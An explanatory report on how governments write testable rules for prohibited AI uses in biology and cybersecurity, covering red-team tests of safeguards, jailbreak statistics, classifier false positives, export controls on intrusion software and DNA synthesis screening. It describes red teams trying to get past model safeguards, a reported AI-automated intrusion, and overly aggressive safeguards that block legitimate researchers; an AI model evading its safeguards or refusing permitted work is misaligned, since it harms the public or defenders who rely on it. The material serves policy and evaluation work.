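# How Governments Define Prohibited AI Uses in Biology and Cybersecurity So That Others Can Test Them

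## What a rule must specify before anyone can test it

General-purpose AI models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini answer questions about laboratory biology and write, read and repair computer code. Governments do not want them to help anyone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A *prohibited use* is one that a rule or policy forbids a model to assist. Attempts to define such uses draw on earlier rules for other technologies and range from export controls on hacking software, which began in 2013, to the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

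The main obstacle is *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a technician might ask a model why a routine reaction for copying DNA has produced nothing. The answer would help a hospital laboratory that tests for infections, but it would also help someone with bad intentions whose reaction had failed in the same way. Similarly, a programmer might paste in some code and ask whether it contains a security flaw in order to repair it, but an intruder with the same code could use the answer to attack it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that in research, a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy.

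A rule such as "the model must not help build a bioweapon" cannot be tested as written, because two testers could both read it correctly and reach opposite conclusions. One might ask a hundred textbook questions about microbiology, get correct answers and report a breach, because a weapon-maker needs microbiology. The other might ask outright for a weapon, get a refusal every time and report that the model complies.

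### The testing bodies

Four government bodies come up repeatedly in this field. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US Department of Commerce formed from its AI Safety Institute in 2025, tests AI models for the US government. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests them for the British government. It has no regulation to enforce, as a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu notes. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, has knowledge of live cyber operations that civilian testers lack.

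A *third-party evaluator*, meaning a tester who neither built the model nor wrote the rule, needs a clear rule because they have only its text to work from. Government testers can settle a doubtful case by asking the colleague who drafted it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives a fair reason for the state to do this work itself, which is that tests that touch national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold, but this does not remove the need for a clear rule.

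### Ability, safeguards and conduct

A rule can cover what a model is able to do, what its safeguards let through, or what a user does with the model. Each requires different evidence, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to prove a claim about another.

A *capability rule* attaches duties to a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained one. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its potential to lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model met the definition even if its developer had fitted safeguards. Under such a rule, a model's refusal to help is not evidence that it is below the threshold, so testers have to measure what it can do without safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's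 draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) advises evaluators to push performance as high as they can by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training the model further. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. This is a practical concern, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, cites reports that outsiders got some models to show more cyber ability than tests before release had measured.

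A *safeguard rule* concerns the measures meant to prevent misuse of a capable model. GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, covers filtering of training data, later training that shapes the model's responses, monitoring and control of access, and the pre-release tests that inform these measures. To test a safeguard rule, the tester leaves the safeguards on and tries to get past them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might do this. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A *red team*, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member gets through and how long it takes. Each response is graded from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer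 the model would give without safeguards. The result is an estimate of how much effort evasion takes, which the developer can compare with the time an attacker might plausibly spend. This is more useful than knowing only whether someone broke through.

A *conduct rule* applies to the user. Criminal law and most company usage policies contain such rules. Evidence of violations comes from account records, investigations and incident reports, mostly after the event. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. No test before release could have produced that finding, because it concerns what one customer did. Incident reports also do not settle whether AI is causing more attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a rise in recorded attacks could reflect help from AI or simply better detection.

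Rewriting a conduct rule as a requirement on safeguards can make it testable. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives the example of a policy that forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model, which it rewrites as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. It recommends that the developer also state which attackers it has in mind and what assumptions it makes. A red team can then test whether the safeguards meet the requirement, though "malicious" is still undefined.

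A test result under one kind of rule does not show whether a model meets another kind. A very capable model with strong safeguards would cross a capability threshold but satisfy a safeguard rule. A weak model with no safeguards would stay below the threshold but fail the safeguard rule. If a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, users can run it on their own machines and remove the safeguards. Laboratory results for those safeguards are then of little use, and the model's capability is what matters.

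### What the text has to fix

Whatever its target, a testable rule needs to specify six things: the act, the actor, the baseline for comparison, the pass mark, the amount of testing and who decides unclear cases.

The prohibited act is hard to define. "Cyberattack" covers a deceptive email, a search for flaws in code and an intrusion that lasts for weeks, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another. In 2025 one AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a hacking contest for high-school students, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a contest for professionals. Whether that system met a threshold for "cyber capability" would have depended on which contest was used to test it. In biology, the choice of which act to specify is often between planning a procedure and carrying it out in a laboratory.

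A rule must specify the actor, because the same model can pass when tested for one actor and fail for another. An explanation that saves a beginner a month of reading may contain nothing new for a trained virologist. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft distinguishes states from non-state actors, and divides the latter into organised groups, lone scientists with advanced training, and lone actors with little expertise.

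The baseline matters because most rules concern *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the AI model than with the other tools available to them. A model that repeats a library book provides information but no uplift to a person who has the book. Official definitions differ on which tools to compare against, and the difference could decide a case. The British institute, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, described the baseline as existing tools such as internet search. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also counts existing AI models among the alternatives. A new model that far outdoes a search engine but only equals last year's free chatbot gives large uplift compared with the search engine but none compared with the chatbot. This gap widens as free models improve, so a rule that doesn't specify the baseline becomes less certain each year it stays in force.

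*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of pass mark can change a test's result. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Seven of the eleven authors did the work while at Amazon. Non-specialists wrote attack plans with and without an AI model, and experts graded the plans. One criterion was instruction as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and the model sometimes reached that level across the domains. Another was *material uplift*, a significant improvement over what people managed with public tools alone, which the team confirmed only for radiological weapons. A regulator would therefore have had grounds to act on biology under the teaching criterion but not under material uplift.

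Company policies often do not set a pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that an outsider cannot test. But OpenAI also commits in its framework to identifying a way to measure each safeguard's efficacy and "an efficacy threshold". If it published a figure for that threshold, outsiders could test the safeguard against it.

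The amount of testing includes the effort behind each attempt as well as the number of attempts. A red team's results from one afternoon are weak evidence of what an attacker could do in six months. The American draft recommends that developers compare the team's skill, time and resources with the attacker's, and make the task easier for the team if it has less of any of these. Somebody also has to judge unclear cases, such as whether a request about a virus's host range counts as "harmful". That decision partly determines the score before the test begins, so two evaluators who decide differently will get different results from the same model.

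The table shows how Gupta and colleagues, who measured ability, and Clymer and colleagues, who describe a test of safeguards, fill in the six items.

| | Gupta and colleagues | Clymer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Writing a plan for an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties | Getting answers to a fixed set of harmful requests |
| Actor | For biology, a person with at least one relevant college course but no completed degree in the field | A novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 |
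| Baseline | Public tools, through an ordinary search engine | The risk that would exist if the developer did not release the assistant |
| Pass mark | A statistically significant and meaningful rise in graded scores | Expected harm below a threshold, T |
| Amount of testing | Three groups of participants, with planning sessions on up to two days | Red-teaming before release and throughout deployment |
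| Judge | Experts who do not know which group wrote a plan | The developer, on the scale from 0 to 1 |

The example gives no value for T, the amount of expected harm that is tolerable. Clymer and colleagues explain how to defend a claim once somebody has chosen that amount, but the choice is political, and an evaluator cannot make it on a government's behalf.

### Two kinds of error

Many safeguards rely on a *classifier*, an automated system that sorts requests or outputs into allowed and blocked. It can block a harmless request, which is a *false positive*, or allow a harmful one, which is a *false negative*. A rule that demands "99% accuracy" doesn't specify which kind of mistake it limits, and the difference is large when harmful requests are rare.

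A hypothetical model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Harmful requests flagged: 99% of 100 = 99, with 1 missed.
- Harmless requests flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999.
- Share of flags that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

About 99 of every 100 flags therefore fall on people who did nothing wrong. The cause is the low *base rate*, the proportion of all requests that are harmful, and the classifier itself may be quite good. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same classifier would flag 990 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. A rule that sets a minimum share of correct flags must also specify the mix of requests, or a developer can meet it by choosing a test set with a high proportion of harmful ones.

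The false positive rate in the first example would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% for about half of the flags to be correct. Developers can usually lower that rate by making the classifier less sensitive, but it then misses more harmful requests. False positives would probably affect people who work on pathogens or network security more than the rest of the public, because their harmless requests look most like harmful ones. The *International AI Safety Report* cautions that overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders.

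### What a clean test record shows

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* attempts without a failure is 3 ÷ *n*. To support a rate below one in a thousand, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and for one in a million, about 3 million.

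A rule that sets a maximum failure rate must state whether the limit applies to each attempt or to each determined attacker, because an attacker can try repeatedly. At a failure rate of 1% per attempt, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and 300 rewordings of one idea are closer to a single trial than to 300. The result holds only for the kinds of attempt that the team made and gives no bound on methods invented later, which is one reason the AI Security Institute recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly after release. A demand for confirmation that a model cannot be jailbroken arose in the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, but no finite number of failed attacks could confirm that.

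### Why biology and cybersecurity differ

In cybersecurity, a tester can often measure the act a rule prohibits. The model attacks an isolated network built for the test, and a program checks whether the model has found a hidden string of text, called a "flag". The test harms nobody, and another team can repeat it. Social engineering, the manipulation of people, is an exception because a realistic test needs human targets.

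In biology, carrying out the prohibited act as a test could create a dangerous organism. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that even studying whether AI helps with weapons, or publishing the study, may inadvertently break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore tend to use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and laboratory trials of uplift among novices depend on them. Researchers who use these substitutes must assume that skill at the safe task carries over to the dangerous one. The test questions can also be hazardous, because a good list of dangerous questions shows a reader what to ask. Testers therefore keep them secret, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists independent safety research among the things that too much secrecy can obstruct. The British institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential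 so that nobody can manipulate the tests, according to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association.

The line between permitted and prohibited uses is arguably easier to draw in biology than in cybersecurity. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft sorts biological and chemical capabilities by the extent of their legitimate uses. Laboratory troubleshooting has many such uses. The draft classes help with spreading a harmful agent, which has very few, as "predominantly harmful". Governments can specify capabilities of this kind in a rule with some confidence, even if hardly anyone can test them directly.

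Defenders in cybersecurity, by contrast, do many of the same things as attackers. They look for flaws in software, write programs that exploit those flaws to prove they are real, and test their employers' networks by trying to break in. They usually differ from criminals in having permission, but a request to a model doesn't reliably show whether the user has it. The institute accepts that developers may be unable to block every misuse of this kind without also blocking some legitimate work. It suggests, among other things, a staged release, in which developers give a highly capable model to organisations whose identity they have verified before releasing it to the public, so that those organisations can find and repair some of the flaws first.

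## Export controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

Governments had trouble telling attackers' tools from defenders' tools long before AI models could write code. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added hacking tools to its control list. Sellers may export a listed product if they first get a government licence, so someone has to be able to tell whether the list covers a given program.

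The Wassenaar control list takes effect through national law. Israeli law refers to the latest version of the list, so additions apply there at once, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*. Other countries have to amend their own lists first, and the United States did not finish doing so until 2022.

### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against their critics. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) gives the example of FinFisher, commercial spyware whose users allegedly targeted some 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers, activists and politicians. Britain led work on the hacking-tool control. France backed a companion control on systems that monitor internet traffic in bulk,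 after evidence emerged that a French company had supplied one to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya.

In an open letter published by Human Rights Watch (2014), campaign groups linked the trade in surveillance tools to arbitrary arrest and torture. In *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes*, Anderson (2014), Access Now and three other organisations applauded the US government for acting against this trade.

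Some evidence suggests that sellers took the controls seriously. By 2015 the Italian spyware company Hacking Team said that it was complying, and German authorities confirmed that they had received applications to export spyware. A licence requirement gives officials the chance to refuse a sale, though this evidence does not show that any government did so.

### The 2013 definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export licensing, reproduced the agreed definition in the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal. A program was "intrusion software" if its makers had specially designed or modified it to get past a computer's defences, and if it also interfered with the computer in one of two ways:

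- Getting past the defences meant avoiding detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or defeating protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the machine.
- Interfering meant extracting or altering data, or changing a program's normal path of execution so that the machine would run instructions from outside.

The definition excluded debuggers and other reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, and software that owners or manufacturers install to track or recover a device.

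These features all concern what a program does on a machine, regardless of whether the machine's owner had agreed to it. The words "specially designed" referred to the maker's purpose, but only the technical purpose of getting past a defence, which authorised testers share with intruders.

The list controlled systems and software for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and "technology" (in export law, technical information) for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. British officials told Privacy International that they had chosen this structure to protect research. Controlling intrusion software itself would have obstructed researchers who share samples of it, and could have required a licence from anyone who crossed a border with an infected device.

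### The 2015 proposal and its reception

On 20 May 2015 BIS proposed to put the 2013 text into US law, with a licence requirement for every destination except Canada. It said the controls would cover penetration-testing products, which attack a network to find its weak points, and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to anything with "rootkit" capabilities, which hide an intruder's presence, or "zero-day exploit" capabilities, which use a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It said it did not know how the rule would affect businesses, and asked them whether it would harm legitimate research.

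The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reports almost 300 comments. Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because the controls could cover its emails, code reviews and bug reports about software flaws. They argued that nobody should ever need a licence to report a bug to the people who can fix it.

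Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, gave examples of defensive work that the wording covered:

- Antivirus companies run captured malware in sandboxes to study it. A sandbox of this kind has to communicate with intrusion software.
- Cisco had released a tool that exploited a flaw in the TeslaCrypt ransomware so that victims could extract the key and recover their files. Bratus thought that such tools met every part of the definition.
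- Students on security courses practise breaking into software that somebody has made vulnerable on purpose.
- Some research tools generate a working exploit for each flaw they find.

Even a harmless demonstration could count as intrusion software. To prove that a Windows program has a flaw, researchers customarily make it run outside instructions that open the Calculator. Bratus concluded that the rule covered every traditional demonstration of this kind, which slightly overstates its reach because the definition also required the code to get past a defence. But as Bratus also pointed out, software makers give low priority to flaws that modern protections already block, so the most useful demonstrations were those that got past these protections, and they were the most likely to fall under the control.

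People who respond to break-ins faced the same difficulty, because they often need to share the intruder's code and explain how it worked. BIS later acknowledged this in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), which describe rapid sharing of such material as vital to securing the internet.

BIS defended the 2015 proposal in a list of answers to common questions. It said the rule would not control information about a vulnerability and its causes, but would control information needed to develop an exploit that reliably defeats protections. Bratus replied that a detailed account of what causes an unknown flaw is exactly the knowledge that lets someone exploit it. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) found that two of the answers contradicted each other. One allowed a researcher to send working demonstration code to a software maker without a licence, while the other said information on preparing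 an exploit for delivery would be controlled.

The definition could also miss harmful software. BIS said in its answers that the control did not cover technical information for developing malware that damages or destroys systems, unless the malware also met the definition of intrusion software. The rule was aimed at spyware, so the omission is understandable, but it meant that a sandbox for studying malware could need a licence even though the plans for a destructive program did not.

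It was also unclear whether the proposal covered some ordinary software, such as automatic updaters, which can bypass protections that stop new software from being installed without the user's involvement. BIS announced that it did not cover them. Export Law Blog's *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons* welcomed that result but called the reasoning "dicey at best".

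Britain had applied a narrower reading of the same Wassenaar text since the start of 2015 and did not require a licence to report a vulnerability. In a 2015 post, EFF argued that the American proposal went much further and disregarded general exemptions in the Wassenaar list. BIS officials assured Privacy International that they did not intend to restrict research on exploits. An outside evaluator could not have known from the text which reading was right.

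### From function to purpose

BIS dropped the proposal, and US officials renegotiated the text with the Wassenaar group in 2016 and 2017. The revised text, which the group published in December 2017, changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", so a sandbox that only observes captured malware arguably no longer qualified. A new note excluded software limited to providing updates that the system's owner or administrator has authorised. Another excluded technical information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Under the American rule, both terms apply only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the repair.

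These changes left the definition of intrusion software as it was. They narrowed the control partly by making it depend on facts that can't be found in the code, such as whether an owner has given permission and why two people are exchanging information.

BIS issued an interim rule based on the new text in October 2021. Its purpose, according to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), an alert from the law firm Wiley, was to help ensure that American companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices". The rule came with a broad exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send controlled items to most destinations without a licence. Whether the exception applies depends mainly on the recipient and the use. For example, an American company might want to export one tool for commanding intrusion software to several different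 customers:

- A private company in a country that is on none of BIS's lists of concern can receive it without a licence.
- A bank in a country on the stricter lists can also receive it without a licence, because banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies get favourable treatment.
- A software company in the same country needs the exporter to have a licence, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
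- A ministry in that country needs the exporter to have a licence even for incident response.
- For any customer in an embargoed country, the exception is unavailable.

Whoever the customer is, the exception also does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission.

The interim rule drew 12 comments, and BIS published the final version in the Federal Register (2022) that May. The drop from almost 300 comments suggests that the new text met many of the earlier objections, though some remained. One commenter warned that companies would have to check researchers for government ties before talking to them, which would discourage cross-border work. BIS agreed that such checks would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement, because without it people acting for hostile governments could obtain the tools.

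BIS expected about 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but no commenter supplied data or another figure. The estimate covers only the half hour or so that each form takes, at $30 an hour. It leaves out much of the work, such as finding out whether a company needs a licence.

### What an outsider could check

The final rule combines questions that a laboratory could answer with others that it could not.

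| Question under the rule | What an outsider needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the program get past defences and then take data or run outside instructions? | The software and a test machine |
| Does a tool generate, command or deliver such programs? | The software and sometimes its design history |
| Is the tool or information already public? | A search of public sources |
| Is the recipient a bank, a private company or part of a government? | Contracts and ownership records |
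| Is the exchange meant to fix a flaw or respond to an incident? | The recipient's job and the reason for the exchange |
| Will somebody use the tool without the system owner's permission? | What the exporter knew, or had reason to know |

Technical tests are the easiest to repeat, but sellers can design around them. Tools with certain encryption features belong to a different export category, which has its own exception. Under the interim rule, a company could have added such features to a hacking tool and exported it under that exception, without the limit on unauthorised use. BIS closed the gap in 2022 by adding the same limit to the encryption exception.

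Questions about the recipient can also have precise answers, although the evidence is outside the software. The final rule treats a utility as a government end user if a foreign government controls at least 25% of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board. Two evaluators with the same company records should agree on whether a utility meets that definition. An individual researcher who may be working for a government is much harder to classify.

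Purpose is the hardest criterion to check. Under BIS's 2022 guidance, the exclusions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response depend on "the end use and the end user". To decide whether they cover a training course, BIS considers who receives the training and why, what the trainer shares, and what the recipients will do with it. In one of its examples, an American professional trains a corporate partner's incident responders in a country on one of the stricter lists. The professional can give them controlled material without a licence, but may need one for the same material if government officials or their consultants attend.

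Investigators can sometimes use emails and contracts to establish afterwards what an exporter knew, but an evaluator cannot determine this from a copy of the software. Several commenters asked BIS to explain when an exporter would have "reason to know" of a forbidden use. BIS referred them to its general guidance on knowing one's customers and declined to write guidance specific to cybersecurity.

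The rule also excludes software and technical information that are already public. This protects open research, but it also lets a government download a free attack framework whose sale might require a licence. The controls therefore work better for the market that prompted them, in which a few companies sell proprietary spyware to customers they can identify, than for attack tools in general.

### Where the rule stands

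The exception was still in force on 6 August 2026, according to *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. BIS had not amended the exception since May 2022. Several commenters had complained that the rule was complicated, and its opening paragraph still contains an error from the 2022 rewrite, citing paragraph (c)(4) for the limits on end use, which are in (c)(5). The controls were written for tools built to command or deliver intrusion software, but in 2026 the US government used export law against a general-purpose AI model, Claude Fable 5.

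## Screening DNA orders and defining dangerous pathogen research

The export controls on hacking tools became hard to check once they depended on questions of purpose and permission. The American rule on screening synthetic DNA orders avoids most of those questions. Sellers compare each order with the genetic sequences of listed organisms, so an outsider can test their screening with samples whose correct results are known. The American policy on dangerous pathogen research raises many more of those questions because it depends on what experts expect an experiment to produce, and there are no known correct answers to check their predictions against.

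### How suppliers screen an order

Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. The customer sends a sequence of letters that stand for nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, and the company sends back the physical molecule. Researchers use this DNA to develop diagnostic tests, crops and medicines, but the same companies could supply parts of a dangerous virus. Concern grew after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse, and government guidance followed.

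The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released a Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024. (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), anyone with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers attested to their own compliance.

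The framework told suppliers to look for and flag any *sequence of concern*, a stretch of genetic code linked to a dangerous organism or toxin. According to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a sequence is of concern if its best match is a sequence from a federally regulated organism or toxin. For American orders, the regulated organisms and toxins are those on the government's list of select agents and toxins. For international orders, they are those on the Commerce Control List, the export list to which BIS also added hacking tools. A sequence is exempt if it is identical to one found in an unregulated organism or toxin. Related organisms share many genes, so without this exception suppliers would flag a great deal of ordinary DNA.

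In practice, a supplier's software does roughly the following:

1. It examines every stretch of 200 nucleotides in the order.
2. It searches a database for the closest known match to each stretch, or to the protein that the stretch would encode.
3. It flags the order if the closest match belongs to a regulated organism and no unregulated organism has the identical sequence.

When the software flags an order, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it rather than automatically refusing it. Suppliers therefore ask about purpose only for the small share of orders that the software flags.

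The framework was due to lower the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides to 50 on 13 October 2026. A shorter minimum catches smaller pieces of a dangerous gene, but short sequences are also more likely to occur in harmless organisms.

### Testing with known answers

The definition specifies the list, the comparison method and the length, so a tester can work out the right answer for a sample in advance. The test is also safe, because the tester sends only a sequence file and nobody makes any DNA.

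The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, built such a test set. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes how six screening tools performed on it. The set had 999 fragments, each 200 nucleotides long. About half came from disease-related genes that NIST had found only in regulated organisms, and the rest came from organisms not known to cause disease. NIST removed the labels, sent the file to four tool developers and ran two more tools itself.

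Every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97% of all fragments correctly. All six tools agreed with NIST's label on 92% of the fragments, and a majority vote among the tools would have classified every fragment correctly. But NIST aimed to choose unambiguous cases, so the results show that the tools handle clear examples well but reveal little about how often they would disagree over ordinary orders.

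In a much larger comparison, *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) ran about 1.1 million sequences through four tools. The sequences came from regulated pathogens and toxins, their unregulated relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered DNA, and included many poorly understood genes. The team counted the tools as agreeing to flag a sequence if at least one flagged it and none cleared it, and as agreeing that it was harmless if at least two cleared it and none flagged it.

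| | Laird and colleagues | Alexanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 999 | About 1.1 million |
| Tools | 6 | 4 |
| Selection | Clear cases | Broad sample, including poorly understood genes |
| Agreement overall | 92% (all tools matched NIST's label) | 80.5% (flag or no flag) |
| Result for regulated organisms and toxins | Each tool caught at least 95% | Tools agreed on 52.8% |
| Direct conflict between tools | At least one tool differed from NIST on 8% | 4.4% |

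The two agreement figures are not strictly comparable because the larger study could count a flag from a single tool as agreement. Even by this looser standard, the tools agreed on only about half of the sequences from regulated organisms and toxins.

In August 2025 NIST began monthly tests of the suppliers themselves, which it describes in NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Each test has 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are dangerous, 200 are harmless and 600 do not count towards the score. To pass, a supplier must catch more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and have an overall accuracy above 75%. These pass marks treat a missed threat as much worse than a false alarm. If accuracy is the share of the 400 graded sequences that a supplier classifies correctly, a supplier that caught all 200 dangerous sequences could wrongly flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones and still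 pass:

(200 + 101) ÷ 400 = 75.25%.

A supplier that flagged everything would score 50% and fail. The lenient pass mark makes some sense because a false alarm leads to a customer check rather than a lost order. However, Laird and colleagues warn that too many false alarms could tire the people who do the checks and cause them to miss a real threat.

As of July 2026, suppliers' median accuracy was 97.9%, well above the pass mark. Their median on dangerous sequences was 96.8%, or six or seven misses in 200, which is only slightly above the pass mark. These medians do not show how many suppliers failed. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) reported general industry support for the pass/fail criteria for NIST's test set.

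A supplier that does well on a labelled exercise may still handle real orders carelessly. In 2025, NIST ordered DNA containing fragments of viral genomes for use in diagnostic standards. After the first supplier flagged the order, NIST placed the same order with others. Suppliers questioned NIST before filling nine of the twelve orders and processed the other three without follow-up. NIST suggests that in those three cases the supplier might not have screened the order, might have judged the sequence safe, or might have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. A customer could not tell which of these had happened, even though failing to screen would be a serious lapse and recognising NIST would be good judgement.

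Publishing the results of such trials would help buyers and regulators, but could also show criminals which suppliers to use. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals for 2030 of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. One goal is for 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic trials. Another is for policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that people with bad intentions can't easily find suppliers that would let their orders through.

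### Where the tools disagree

Most disagreements between tools arise because the framework's definition refers to organisms, while people worry about what a gene does. Alexanian and colleagues point out that even in very dangerous bacteria, most genes have little to do with what makes the organism a threat. Suppliers have therefore generally exempted "housekeeping" genes, which keep a cell running. But no official guidance defines the term, and in the NIST comparison one tool classified a gene as housekeeping and cleared it, although NIST had labelled it as contributing to disease.

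Nobody knows what many genes do. In the larger study, the tools had too little evidence to assess about 15% of the sequences, and sequences from regulated fungi were especially common in this group. The team argues that genes too poorly understood to assess are probably also hard to misuse. That is a reasonable guess, but each new discovery could change it, so a supplier may later have to flag a gene that it clears today.

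Harmless relatives of dangerous organisms cause false alarms. More than half of the false alarms that Laird and colleagues recorded came from K-12, a harmless and common laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that has disease-causing relatives. The exception for sequences found in unregulated organisms should clear such cases, but two careful suppliers could apply it and reach different results. The guidance does not specify whether the match has to be in the DNA or in the protein it encodes, and the result can also depend on which genomes a tool's database contains and how biologists have classified them.

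NIST also acknowledges that AI could be used to design entirely new sequences that current screening tools would not detect.

Alexanian and colleagues belong to a consortium that is trying to settle the disputed cases with written criteria, which members amend by rough consensus. The first version covers human viruses that could cause a pandemic, several classes of low-risk genes and regulated toxins. It reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for regulated viruses but by only 10.7% overall, and it does not yet cover the most dangerous bacteria. Talking through disagreements also helps, as one tool in the NIST comparison had produced many more false alarms before its developers took part in such discussions.

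Several members of the consortium work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. They have the necessary expertise, but they are also helping to write the standard that others will use to judge them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists the risk of an industry gaining too much influence over its own regulation as one of the main challenges for screening policy.

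EBRC wants the official definition to go beyond lists of organisms and reflect the hazard of each sequence. This would better separate dangerous genes from harmless ones in the same organism. It would also require more scientific judgement, making the answer key for tests harder to write.

### The November 2026 policy and the bills in Congress

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The new policy keeps the link to federal funding but no longer relies mainly on suppliers' assurances. Suppliers will have to send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified, confirm customers' identities and keep records for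 at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

NIST will maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. If every screener applies the same list in the same way, two assessors should nearly always agree on whether the policy requires a flag, but whether the list itself is right will depend on NIST. The agency will also run adversarial tests of screeners and suppliers. As of 1 October 2026, it was still developing a test set for the 50-nucleotide minimum, and its new duties are subject to available funding. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomes the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*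 (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*.

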